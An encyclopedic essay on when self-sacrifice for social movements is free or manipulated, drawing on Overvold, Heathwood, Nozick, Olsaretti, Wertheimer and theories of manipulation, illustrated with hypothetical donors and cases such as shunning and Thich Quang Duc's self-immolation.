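# Free and manipulated self-sacrifice in social movements

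## What counts as a sacrifice for a cause

Self-sacrifice in social movements means giving up money, careers, health or sometimes life for a shared cause. Religious orders, armies, protest campaigns and charities rely on it to some degree. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers have each asked when people make such sacrifices freely, mostly without reading one another's work. The answer matters to relatives deciding whether to step in and to courts deciding whether to undo a gift.

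Ines and Martin, two hypothetical members of the same movement, each gave it their entire savings of $40,000 in the same week. Ines had read the accounts and knew what the money would buy. Before giving, she discussed the gift with friends outside the movement and waited three months. Martin had not seen the accounts. All his friends were members, he lived in a house the group rented, and the organisers wanted his answer before that evening's meeting ended.

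No one could tell the two transfers apart from the bank records alone. Interviews might not help much either, because Ines and Martin could both sincerely say that they gave gladly. Any difference between them has to lie in what each knew before giving, whom each could talk to, and how long each had to decide. Even these facts would not be proof, because Martin might have given the money anyway if he had seen the accounts and had a year to think.

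### Giving something up

Sacrifice here means knowingly giving up something of value to oneself for another person or a cause. "Knowingly" means that the person knows about the loss. Martin knows that his savings are gone, so he has made a sacrifice, even if he doesn't know where they went.

What should the loss be measured against? Murphy's *But Does It Hurt?* illustrates the problem with invented donors to effective altruism, a movement for finding out how to do the most good. Sally takes home $60,000 a year. She sells her car and moves to a smaller apartment so that she can live on $20,000 instead of $30,000 and give away the difference. Nora inherits an investment that pays $10,000 a year, gives away every payment, and lives as she did before. Brenda inherits a small apartment building and moves in, which leaves her with an extra $10,000 a year to give away. She makes friends with the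 tenants and ends up happier than she was.

Murphy treats only Sally as having made a real sacrifice, which is correct if we compare each woman's situation with the year before. But Nora could have spent that $10,000 on herself, and Brenda could have kept the building, the friends and the money. All three gave something up compared with what they could have done instead, though Sally's loss was much more painful than the others'.

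Many philosophers want a stricter test, on which a sacrifice must leave the person worse off overall. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, considers a donor who would feel so guilty about keeping the money that they are better off giving it away. On the strict test, that donor sacrifices nothing. The looser definition suits the study of movements better, because members often get something back, such as company and a sense of purpose, and it would be odd if those benefits meant the $40,000 no longer counted as a sacrifice. It is still worth knowing whether a member ends up worse off overall, and there is an argument that nobody who acts willingly ever does.

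### Overvold's puzzle

The argument comes from the philosopher Mark Overvold. His target was a family of theories on which a person's welfare, or self-interest, consists in getting what they would most want if they knew all the facts. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that such theories make self-sacrifice impossible. As *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* lays out his conditions, an act of self-sacrifice has to bring a loss of well-being that the person expects, it has to be voluntary, and the person has to have had an alternative that they correctly saw would serve them better. The trouble then takes four steps:

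1. Someone who acts voluntarily does what they most want to do.
2. If they also know all the relevant facts, it is what they most want with full information.
3. On the target theory, whatever a person most wants with full information is best for them.
4. So a voluntary, fully informed act is always best for the person who does it, and there was never a better alternative to pass up.

Appealing to duty does not solve this problem, because Overvold uses "want" for any motive. In his sense, a person who acts from duty wants to do their duty.

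Heathwood's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He owns almost nothing except a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes the death look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy lives. In Heathwood's description, the life the father turned down would have been long and mostly satisfying, with spells of guilt that he would have got over, and his sons would have done a little less well. Almost anyone would say that the father gave up a good life for his children, but the theory implies that he chose the life that was better for him.

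Overvold's solution was to count only some desires towards welfare, namely those for things that could not happen unless the person existed. The father's sons could go to college whether or not he was alive, so his desire for that doesn't count, but his desire for a long life does. He can therefore want his sons to go to college more than anything else and still be worse off for paying their fees. Richard Brandt, who had once held the kind of theory under attack, came to accept the objection to it, but in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* he found this repair counterintuitive. Heathwood objects that it excludes too much. When a fan's team wins, something has gone well for the fan, even though the team could have won if the fan had never been born.

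Heathwood's alternative excludes no desires but counts them differently. It adds up how far each life would satisfy the desires the father would have while living it, rather than relying on which life he prefers when he chooses. The long life contains decades of satisfied desires and the short one very few, so the long life is better for him even though he prefers the short one. A person can know this about their own future and not be moved by it. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan either a life of decadence, which she would enjoy while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil, which she would hate while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the life of toil, and although nothing about her choice is confused, she will be worse off.

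Smaller cases are harder. Suppose Alice skips a night of dancing to volunteer at a soup kitchen. She stays there all evening, so presumably it is where she most wants to be, which makes it unclear whether she has lost anything. Heathwood answers that the value of the missed evening depends on the desires she would have had while dancing, such as for a particular song or partner, and that satisfying them could easily have made for a better night. If she would have spent the whole time wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is less clear that going there was a sacrifice. That seems right, although it means that the size of a sacrifice can depend on what someone would have wanted in a situation that never happened.

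Both repairs separate welfare from desire, which matters a good deal in Martin's case. If whatever he most wanted were good for him, a group could make handing over his savings good for him just by getting him to want it most. The full-information clause avoids this result if the organisers lied, since he might not have wanted to give had he known the truth. It doesn't avoid it if they told no lies but changed what he cared about until he cared about little besides the cause. Once welfare and desire are separate, we can say that both Martin and Ines wanted to give and that giving hurt them.

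Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to sacrifice is not a reliable guide to whether sacrificing is good for them. *The link between sacrifice and relational and personal well-being* (2020) pooled 82 data sets, covering 32,053 people, on sacrifices for a partner or a relationship. People who were motivated to sacrifice tended to have higher well-being and better relationships, but actually making sacrifices was associated with lower personal well-being. These are correlations from research on couples, so they are at most suggestive about social movements.

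### Voluntary or not, for self or for "unself"

Overvold's definition requires a sacrifice to be voluntary, but only in the very thin sense that the person does what they most want to do, given the options. A parent who hands their savings to a kidnapper to get a child back meets this condition. The parent knowingly gives up something of value for someone else's sake, so the act is a sacrifice, but nobody would call it free. In the fuller sense that matters for movements, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because every alternative is unacceptable. Philosophers dispute the details, which belong to the discussion of force and coercion.

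The definition used here does not require a sacrifice to be voluntary. If it did, "forced sacrifice" would be a contradiction, and we would have to settle whether Martin acted freely before we could say that he had sacrificed anything. The words "for the sake of" still exclude some cases. A member who pays only to escape a beating is a victim of extortion and has given nothing for the cause.

They also exclude most of what athletes mean by sacrifice. Nielsen (2025), in *The Sacrifices We Choose to Make*, distinguishes sacrifice for self, enduring something hard for one's own ends, from sacrifice for "unself", his word for everything beyond one's own interests. The tennis player Rafael Nadal sacrificed for self when he trained through injuries, and so did Aron Ralston, the climber who cut off his own arm to free himself from a boulder. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his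 friends sacrifices for unself, as does someone who gives anonymously to a food bank.

Nielsen admits that the two are often hard to separate. He suggests that people who sacrifice for others partly come to see the others' good as their own, so it does not entirely feel like sacrifice. If he is right, a member's report that "it didn't feel like giving anything up" is weak evidence either way. Ines might say it because her sense of self has grown, while Martin might say it because the group has left him little sense of self to compare with.

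### The movements in question

A high-commitment movement is a group with a shared cause that asks members for large amounts of money, time, risk or obedience. The term is neutral and applies to monasteries and volunteer lifeboat crews. Many of the modern cases come from three overlapping communities.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then acts on the answer. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, the movement has no central organisation and sets no required level of giving, though some people pledge 10% of their income. Its main causes are global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. Global health and development received more than 60% of the grant money from associated organisations between 2012 and 2023. The Centre is describing its own movement, however, and there can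 be informal pressure without a formal rule. The newsletter has over 60,000 subscribers, and presumably few of them live like Sally, so not all of EA counts as high-commitment.

The rationalist community is a subculture devoted to better reasoning that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. It is closely linked to concern about AI risk. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer, traces it to internet forums of the early 2000s, where people hoped to use probability theory to overcome the mind's known biases. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) begins its account with the blog Overcoming Bias, around 2006, and treats rationalists and effective altruists as one "EA formation". The Centre for Effective Altruism says the two are different and that many people in one do not align with the other.

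The AI safety movement is trying to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, including causing human extinction. Its members disagree about how likely that is. Olvera (2026), writing as an insider in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that many people in AI safety do not believe AI will kill everyone. They also disagree about tactics. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies. Someone deciding how much to give up for this cause will therefore get very different answers depending on whom they ask.

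Any of these groups can influence a member in several ways, and Cohen (2025) sets out the related concepts in *An Elusive Concept*. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence and leaves them to judge. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that works by bypassing reason, by trickery or by pressure, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse, and Kiener, in *Coercion*, also includes the direct use of physical force.

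### Free, wise and right

People who argue about a sacrifice tend to confuse three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the person made it freely, whether it was wise given what they gave up and what else they could have done, and whether the cause is right.

Murphy's fourth donor, Natalie, lives exactly as Sally does, on $20,000 of her $60,000. Her employer offered her a promotion with the same duties and $10,000 more in take-home pay, which would have covered her extra giving. She knew this and turned the promotion down. Nobody pushed her, so the sacrifice was free, and the cause may be excellent, but she did not need to make the sacrifice.

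Martin's case can illustrate the reverse. Suppose the movement spent his $40,000 on malaria nets, which saved several children. The cause is right, and an impartial adviser might even have recommended the gift. The nets would work just as well if the organisers had tricked him. Ines and Martin gave to the same movement, so the merits of its cause cannot explain the difference between them.

People can also act out of conviction for a monstrous cause. First Things' *Self-transcendence and sacrifice* recounts a passage in Halbertal's book *On Sacrifice* about Heinrich Himmler, who presented the murder of the Jews as a frightening duty that called on the killers to become "superhumanly inhuman". A man may sincerely feel that he is overcoming himself for something higher, but that feeling does not show that anyone forced him, nor does it justify the cause.

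Even careful writers confuse these questions. Nielsen mentions more than 200 people in India who burned themselves in protest at a plan to reserve university places for lower castes. He judges the cause a bad one, and supposes that many of the protesters lacked meaning in their own lives and mistook the gesture for it. He may be right, but the essay offers no evidence about their states of mind, and the badness of the cause doesn't show what those were.

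Nielsen's main case is Thich Quang Duc, a 66-year-old Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon on 11 June 1963 to protest against the government's treatment of Buddhists. At least three younger monks had volunteered before him, but the committee organising the protests turned them down as too impulsive and insisted on a calm elder. A monk who had lived with him for the previous year described him as lucid, and independent witnesses noted his clear speech. Within months the United States had dropped its support for the government and backed a coup. Nielsen takes this to show that the sacrifice was not in vain, but Quang Duc could not have known it would happen, and it has no bearing on how freely he chose. The committee's rejection of the younger monks is some evidence that he chose freely. But the committee also wanted the protest to happen, and it had his offer for only two days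 before he died.

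## Voluntary choice, force and coercion

Martin, who gave his $40,000 before the evening's meeting ended, could have said no. Nobody blocked the door, and the organisers may have had the right to ask. Robert Nozick would judge whether Martin gave voluntarily by asking whether anyone overstepped their rights in narrowing his options, while Serena Olsaretti would ask whether he gave because he had no acceptable alternative.

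### Rights or acceptable alternatives

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limits the person's alternatives. If nature limits them, the choice is voluntary, just as someone who would rather fly, but can't, still walks voluntarily. If other people limit them, the choice is non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. On this view, a worker who must take a job or starve may still take it voluntarily, though people often say otherwise.

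Nozick's main example is a marriage market. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men want to marry, and everyone agrees on how to rank the other sex from A to Z. The two As marry each other, which rules out the match that each B wanted most. The Bs then marry each other, and so on down to the two Zs, who can marry each other or stay single. Each Z would have preferred any of the twenty-five people ranked higher. Nozick holds that the Zs still marry voluntarily, because everyone else only exercised a right. He says a worker also chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone whose choices shaped the worker's options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

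Olsaretti, a political philosopher, began her case against this account in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) and developed it in a book, *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). Hirose, in a review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, sets out the reasoning she attacks:

1. If an employer acts within his rights, he does not infringe the worker's rights.
2. If he does not infringe the worker's rights, he does not make the worker unfree.
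3. If the worker is not unfree, the worker acts voluntarily.
4. So when the employer limits the worker's choice but stays within his rights, the worker still acts voluntarily.

Olsaretti rejects step 3. She distinguishes freedom, which concerns what nothing prevents a person from doing, from voluntariness, which concerns why the person does it. She defines a non-voluntary, or forced, choice as one made because every alternative is unacceptable, and she holds that the standard of acceptability has to be objective. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, illustrates why with a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. Nobody would say that this guest is forced to drink it.

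De Jasay objects in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that Olsaretti's account allows people to be forced without anyone forcing them. It does, but we also say that a storm forced a crew to throw their cargo overboard. Nozick's account has an odder result. If a man takes a dreadful job because he has no food, he takes it voluntarily if his crops failed but not if his neighbours stole them, although his options and reasons are the same in both cases. Nozick's account helps in deciding whether to blame a movement, but Olsaretti's is more useful for finding out whether a member acted freely, because it starts from the member's reasons.

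### The two cities

Olsaretti uses two invented women to separate freedom from voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. Olsaretti considers her free to leave, but says she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impassable wire fence, but she is happy there and has no wish to leave. Olsaretti considers her unfree, but says she stays voluntarily. For Nozick, Daisy also stays voluntarily, since a desert is a fact of nature.

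Closed groups can resemble either city. Suppose a commune has an unlocked gate and a member with no money, no recent work history and no friends outside. The leaders are right when they say she is free to leave, but she may be staying only because she has nowhere else to go. Suppose another commune locks its gate and keeps everyone's passports, and one contented member has never thought of leaving. She stays voluntarily, but that doesn't excuse the lock, which would stop her from leaving if she changed her mind.

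Two people in the desert city can also differ in whether they stay voluntarily. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that, on Olsaretti's view, someone who knows they have no acceptable alternative still acts voluntarily if they would have made the same choice with better options. Daisy's neighbour stays voluntarily, out of love for the place and not because of the desert. We therefore can't tell which members of a group stay voluntarily just from how hard it is to leave. The members may not know either, since it is hard to be sure what one would do if leaving were easy.

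Whether a member's choice is voluntary depends largely on which alternatives count as unacceptable. Olsaretti counts going without food, water or shelter as unacceptable. *Voluntariness and Migration* (Ottonelli and Torresi, 2024) applies the same idea to migrants and adds some social needs: being with one's family, associating with other people and not suffering severe humiliation. A member who could find a job and a flat if she left, but would lose everyone she knows, has an acceptable alternative on Olsaretti's list but may have none on the longer one. The longer list seems closer to the truth, because few people would call a life without family or friends acceptable just because their physical needs were met.

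Ottonelli and Torresi also argue that we shouldn't apply a stricter test to migrants' choices than to other people's. People marry, have children and buy houses under all sorts of pressure, and we still treat these as their own choices. The same standard should apply to nuns and activists.

On their account, a member can also join a movement voluntarily but make sacrifices for it non-voluntarily. Normally, someone who voluntarily chooses a goal also voluntarily chooses the means to it, because they could give up the goal. But people build their lives around their goals, and they may learn what the means are only when they would lose too much by giving up the goal. Suppose a volunteer joins a movement at twenty and is told at thirty that she must hand over her inheritance to stay. By then her work, her friends and her plans all depend on the movement, so her joining freely is little evidence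 that she hands over the inheritance voluntarily.

### Threats, offers and baselines

A desert can force Daisy to stay, but almost all theorists agree that coercion takes a coercer. Most modern discussion starts from a 1969 essay by Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion puts into a simplified list of conditions. Applied to an organiser who wants to keep a member from leaving, they run as follows:

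1. The organiser aims to keep the member from leaving.
2. The organiser tells her something to that end.
3. What the organiser tells her is that, if she leaves, the organiser will do something that makes leaving less attractive than staying.
4. She finds this credible.
5. She stays.
6. Part of her reason for staying is to make the announced consequence less likely.

If she leaves anyway, the organiser has only attempted coercion. Some theorists don't require coercion to succeed, and Kiener notes that they tend to focus on what the coercer does rather than on whether the victim is to blame or has validly consented.

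An organiser who coerces someone usually threatens to make her worse off, whereas an offer would make her better off if she accepted. Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, the situation from which "worse off" is measured. A robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". People normally keep both their money and their lives when they meet a stranger, so the robber's proposal makes them worse off. A patient who turns down the drug is no worse off than before the company's offer.

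Nozick saw that "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the slave should not be beaten at all. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

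Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* shaped later work, relied more directly on morality. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, often because it would violate their rights. A threat is coercive only if the person also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Threatening to trample someone's flowers unless they commit murder is wrong, but it is not coercive, because they can reasonably refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that Wertheimer allowed for several baselines, with the choice among them depending on what is at issue.

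Suppose the organisers had told Martin to give his savings or lose his room. If he had a lease, this would be a threat. If he was a guest with no right to stay, Wertheimer's test may treat it as an offer to let him stay in exchange for his savings. But some offers look coercive too. In David Zimmerman's example, a destitute person on an island accepts a job at very low pay from an employer who has been preventing anyone from building boats. The job is no improvement on what the worker would have had without that interference. Organisers who kept Martin's wages or documents and then offered him a room would be doing much the same thing. If they had only persuaded him to give up his old flat, the comparison would be weaker, because he could have refused.

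### The threat to shun

Shunning is a harder case, because the threat is only to stop seeing someone. Jehovah's Witnesses are the best-known modern example. Grendele, Bapir-Tardy and Flax (2023), in *Experiencing Religious Shunning*, describe a close community whose members often share hobbies and sometimes business ties as well as beliefs. Someone the community shuns may lose friends, family and customers at once. *Shunning from the Jehovah's Witness Community* argues that the threat of shunning is itself controlling and coercive.

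The obvious reply is that nobody has a right to anyone else's friendship. Nozick suggested, very tentatively, that a person has a right to a relationship only if the other person is willing to have it. If so, a friend who withdraws from someone leaving the community takes away nothing she was owed. On Wertheimer's test, the community has then not threatened her, so it cannot have coerced her.

The result is different if the baseline is what usually happens. Most friendships survive a change of belief, so shunning makes the leaver much worse off by comparison. She would surely prefer this baseline, so Nozick's 1969 rule seems to make shunning a threat, even though his 1974 account makes her decision to stay voluntary. But if the group has always shunned people who leave, everyone expects shunning, and it becomes the baseline, just as the daily beatings did.

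A more promising approach is to look at how the community ties the withdrawal to a demand. Blackmail often works by threatening something lawful. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using the report to extract consent is not. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Stephen White thinks the wrong lies in making the victim responsible for whether the threatener acts, a burden she should not have to carry. A congregation that tells everyone to cut contact with a member until she comes back puts that burden on her, while a friend who drifts away because the two have nothing left to talk about does not. This seems a sensible place to draw the line.

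Some of the people who withdraw from a leaver may also owe them more than friends do. Zu Hohenlohe (2024) treats shunning under the European Convention on Human Rights as a conflict among the rights of the community, the former believer and the family. The right to family life can count for or against the community's freedom of religion, and she pays particular attention to minors. Children have a claim to their parents' care that adults don't have to their friends' company, so warning a child that they will lose that care would count as a threat even on a strict test of rights.

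Suppose, though, that everyone involved is an adult and that the shunning isn't coercion. Olsaretti holds that people make some non-voluntary choices without anyone coercing them, so a member who stays only because she can't face losing everyone may still be staying non-voluntarily. Exit costs, meaning what members would lose by leaving, vary. One friend's ultimatum is usually bearable, but John Stuart Mill thought that wider disapproval could be as effective as law against anyone who depended on other people's goodwill, and that shutting people out of earning a living was as bad as imprisoning them.

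Whether she stays voluntarily also doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. Kiener points out that a threat can be serious enough to count as wrongful interference but too slight to invalidate consent. Courts also have their own tests for deciding whether to undo a gift.

### What the chooser believes

Olsaretti originally defined a non-voluntary choice by the alternatives a person actually has. Colburn objected that people act on the alternatives they think they have. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe because she expects to die otherwise, but the gun is empty. Later the same robber threatens another manager, Grace, who has heard about Hilda and assumes that the gun is empty. She opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers, but this time the gun is loaded. Hilda acted non-voluntarily although she had an acceptable alternative, while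 Grace acted voluntarily although she had none, because the danger played no part in her decision.

Olsaretti (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepted the point entirely. Under her revised definition, which Bornschein quotes, a choice is non-voluntary when a person makes it because the alternatives they believe they face are unacceptable. This holds even if they could have found out the truth earlier. Colburn says, in effect, that we might blame a member for never reading the movement's critics, but that this is a separate judgment from whether she later saw herself as having a choice.

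A false belief makes a choice non-voluntary only if it is about the facts, not about what counts as acceptable. Hilda was wrong about a fact but right that being shot is unacceptable, whereas the champagne drinker knows the facts but has an unreasonable standard. So a member who wrongly believes that she would starve outside the group stays non-voluntarily, while one who believes that outsiders live comfortable but contemptible lives stays voluntarily. This distinction is awkward because a group can teach either belief. Olsaretti herself asked in her reply whether we are justified in counting some kinds of belief and not others. If we keep the restriction, this account of force doesn't cover a group that corrupts its members' standards, and we need an account of manipulation to explain what is wrong with doing so.

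### Giving everything to save the world

Clara, another invented donor, gives a movement everything she owns because she believes that the world will otherwise end. Suppose first that she correctly believes her own gift will make the difference. An asteroid is coming, and her money pays for the last part of the rocket that will deflect it. If she refuses, she dies along with everyone else. On Olsaretti's account, she gives non-voluntarily, even though she fully understands the situation and nobody has wronged her. On Nozick's account, she gives voluntarily, because the asteroid is a fact of nature.

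Next, suppose there is no asteroid, but the organisers sincerely believe there is one and have convinced Clara. She is now in Hilda's position, and she still gives non-voluntarily.

Finally, suppose that the organisers made the asteroid up. Clara's reasons are the same as before, so the verdict is too. The organisers defrauded her, but it is doubtful that they coerced her, because they predicted a disaster and never threatened to cause one. The Stanford entry similarly says that false warnings arguably violate a person's autonomy but seem different from coercion.

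Olsaretti's revised definition therefore gives the same answer in three cases that we would want to distinguish. It depends on the pressure Clara believed she was under, so calling her gift non-voluntary does not imply that the movement did anything wrong. Ottonelli and Torresi's further condition identifies the two false alarms. It makes a choice non-voluntary if the choice rests on false information and the person would have chosen differently had they known the truth. It would also cover Martin if the organisers had misled him about the accounts he never saw and those accounts would have put him off. But it doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, and to do that we have to find out what the organisers knew.

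We might want a court to return Clara's money if the organisers lied, but we would hardly want that if her gift saved the world. Bornschein makes the related point that if the law refused to enforce any agreement that someone entered for lack of an acceptable alternative, very poor people could make almost no binding agreements and would find it even harder to escape poverty.

In real movements, one person's gift almost never decides whether the world survives. Suppose Clara thinks that there is a 10% chance of human extinction and that her money lowers it by one in ten million. She faces practically the same danger whether she gives or not, so fear for her own life can't force her to give. Colburn similarly says that a drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid dying early does so voluntarily, because one more drink is unlikely to kill anyone. Clara may still have a very good reason to give,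 since lowering the risk by one in ten million saves 800 of the world's eight billion people on average. But that is a moral reason, and it is not obvious that moral reasons can force anyone to act.

### Can conscience force anyone?

There is a simple argument that they can:

1. A choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe that every alternative is unacceptable.
2. An option that moral duty rules out is unacceptable.
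3. Clara believes that duty rules out keeping her money, and she gives it away for that reason.
4. So Clara gives it away non-voluntarily.

Colburn objects that the same argument applies to anyone who does the right thing because it is right. A strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in, because walking on would be unacceptable. If that makes the rescue non-voluntary, then conscience is a kind of force, and the swimmer deserves no praise. People who say they "can do no other" may be expressing a deep commitment, and it would be strange to treat them like victims of a robbery.

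Colburn therefore rejects premise 2 in the sense that the argument needs. He counts an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser, because the prospect of that harm is what forces the choice. No comparable harm threatens the swimmer. So Clara gives voluntarily if she gives because it is right, but not if she gives because she expects to burn in hell otherwise. If each reason would have been enough on its own, Colburn counts the gift as voluntary, though he admits that it may be very hard to know whether each was enough.

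Colburn's restriction does not always exclude conscience, however, because a person's well-being, on his account, includes that of anyone whose good they take for their own. He needs something like this to explain why a parent who pays a kidnapper acts non-voluntarily. But devoted members of a movement may take the good of all humanity for their own. If Clara does, the loss of 800 strangers is a loss to her, and her conscience counts as force. Colburn only sketches his account of well-being, and a fuller version would have to limit this clause to close ties such as a parent's to a child.

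Olsaretti disagrees with the restriction and thinks the moral character of someone's options can make their choice non-voluntary. She distinguishes two senses of "voluntary". In one, an act is voluntary if it comes from the person's own deliberation, and this is what earns praise. In the other, an act is voluntary if nothing forced it, and this is what makes it fair to leave the person with the losses. The swimmer who ruins a watch during the rescue can then deserve both praise for the rescue and compensation for the watch.

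Colburn replies that the compensation has a simpler explanation. Perhaps people should not lose money for doing their duty, or perhaps we want the next swimmer not to hesitate. Ottonelli and Torresi reject the assumption behind Olsaretti's worry, that people must bear all the costs of whatever they choose voluntarily. For example, states subsidise childcare even though parents choose to have children. Ottonelli and Torresi would rather separate a dissident's two choices. She voluntarily sticks to her principles, and then persecution forces her to flee. White South Africans who left because they could not stand to live under apartheid, and had no persecution to fear, left voluntarily. On this approach, Clara can give everything voluntarily and still have a claim to help when she can't pay her rent.

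Colburn seems right about the swimmer, but his view has a consequence that is hard to accept in another case. In his own example, Carlos takes a farm job handling dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. That choice is non-voluntary. But if Carlos could also grow coca for the drug trade in safe conditions, and refuses on principle, Colburn accepts that he takes the farm job voluntarily, because he has an alternative that would not harm him. Otherwise, Colburn argues, we could not praise Carlos for refusing.

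A manipulative group could exploit this. Suppose the organisers tell Martin that he will sleep on the street unless he hands over his savings, and he has nowhere else to go. He pays non-voluntarily. If they add that he can keep his room by persuading his sister to hand over her savings instead, and he pays to protect her, then on Colburn's account he pays voluntarily. Adding an option too shameful to take should not make his payment voluntary. We can avoid this result by asking what each person acts to escape. The swimmer is not escaping anything, whereas Martin pays to stay off the street, and his conscience only rules out doing so at his sister's expense.

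## Manipulation, persuasion and social pressure

Suppose the organisers never threatened Martin. They showed a film about children dying of malaria, reminded him what his last holiday had cost, and told him, truthfully, that eleven of his friends had already given their savings. Martin then gave his own. Nobody coerced him, but it would be hard to say they simply persuaded him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces manipulation with an example in which Irving gives Tonya reasons to change her plans and fails to persuade her. He can still exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, play on her fears, warn her that her friends will think less of her, or nag. These tactics leave most of her mind unchanged, unlike the total reprogramming that philosophers often imagine when discussing free will. People readily call all these tactics manipulation, but it is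 hard to say what they have in common.

People also use the word "manipulation" for changing someone's situation. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) retells a case from Joel Rudinow in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man, so he climbs a water tower and the police bring him back. He fools the police but not the admitting officer, who now has no real choice but to let him in. Changing someone's situation this way raises the same questions as force. Guilt, fear and praise work on the mind and need a separate account.

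### Bypassing reason

One tempting view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason instead of engaging it. The example that best supports this view is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke. Because they don't notice the suggestion, they can't weigh it or reject it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has far less effect, but if it did work this way, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation.

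By that standard, though, none of Irving's tactics is manipulative, because Tonya thinks about all of them. Martin also thought about whether to give. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum relax the standard by requiring only that the influence be hidden, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. But people usually notice a guilt trip or peer pressure, and these often work anyway. If we relax the standard again and count every non-rational influence, we also have to count wearing a suit to a job interview, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what somebody is like to work with.

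Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that manipulation can work through the target's own reasoning. In one of his cases, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at his rallies so that religious voters will conclude he is like them. The plan depends on their ability to draw that conclusion. In another, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life would be pointless without God. James presents Jacques with the most powerful arguments for atheism, and Jacques reflects on them for some time and then kills himself. James manipulated Jacques even though Jacques reasoned consistently from what he believed.

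### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed a broader test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia groups with other accounts of manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago fits this account because he gives Othello false beliefs, as well as suspicions and a jealousy that nothing in the situation warrants.

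A group may also teach its members to despise life outside it. Olsaretti's account of force leaves this case out, but the leaders are using trickery if they know that outsiders live decent lives, because they have misled the members into judging those lives by a faulty standard.

Noggle judged whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own ideals, just as lying depends on what the liar thinks is true. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. A leader who sincerely despises the outside world and teaches members to despise it is not manipulating them on Noggle's account, but may well be on Hanna's. The difference matters a lot for movements, because recruiters are often the most sincere believers. Noggle's account seems better for deciding whether to blame the leader, and Hanna's for working out what has happened to the member.

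The hardest cases for either version involve no trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. She may be right to believe him and to worry, so her beliefs and feelings need not be faulty, yet this is a very clear case of manipulation.

Gorin adds a stranger example, in which someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To build trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything she came to believe was true, but if she later found the plan in his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

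### Pressure

In their book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward, but much easier than refusing a robber. If we think of manipulation as pressure, it falls between persuasion, which involves none, and coercion, which involves more than we can reasonably expect anyone to resist.

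Defining manipulation as pressure works well for nagging, sulking and Mark's lunch. It doesn't work for Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello, and most people who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers nearly every case but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both lead people into mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgment.

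However, probably not everyone who gives in to pressure is making a mistake. In another of Klenk's examples, Taylor hates drinking but drinks with his fraternity because he needs to keep a cheap room in an expensive city. His choice might be sensible.

Klenk instead distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by how the influencer chose the method. A persuader picks a method because it helps the other person see what reasons they have, while a manipulator picks whatever works, whether or not it does that. The test is whether the influencer would have switched methods if this one hadn't revealed any reasons. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

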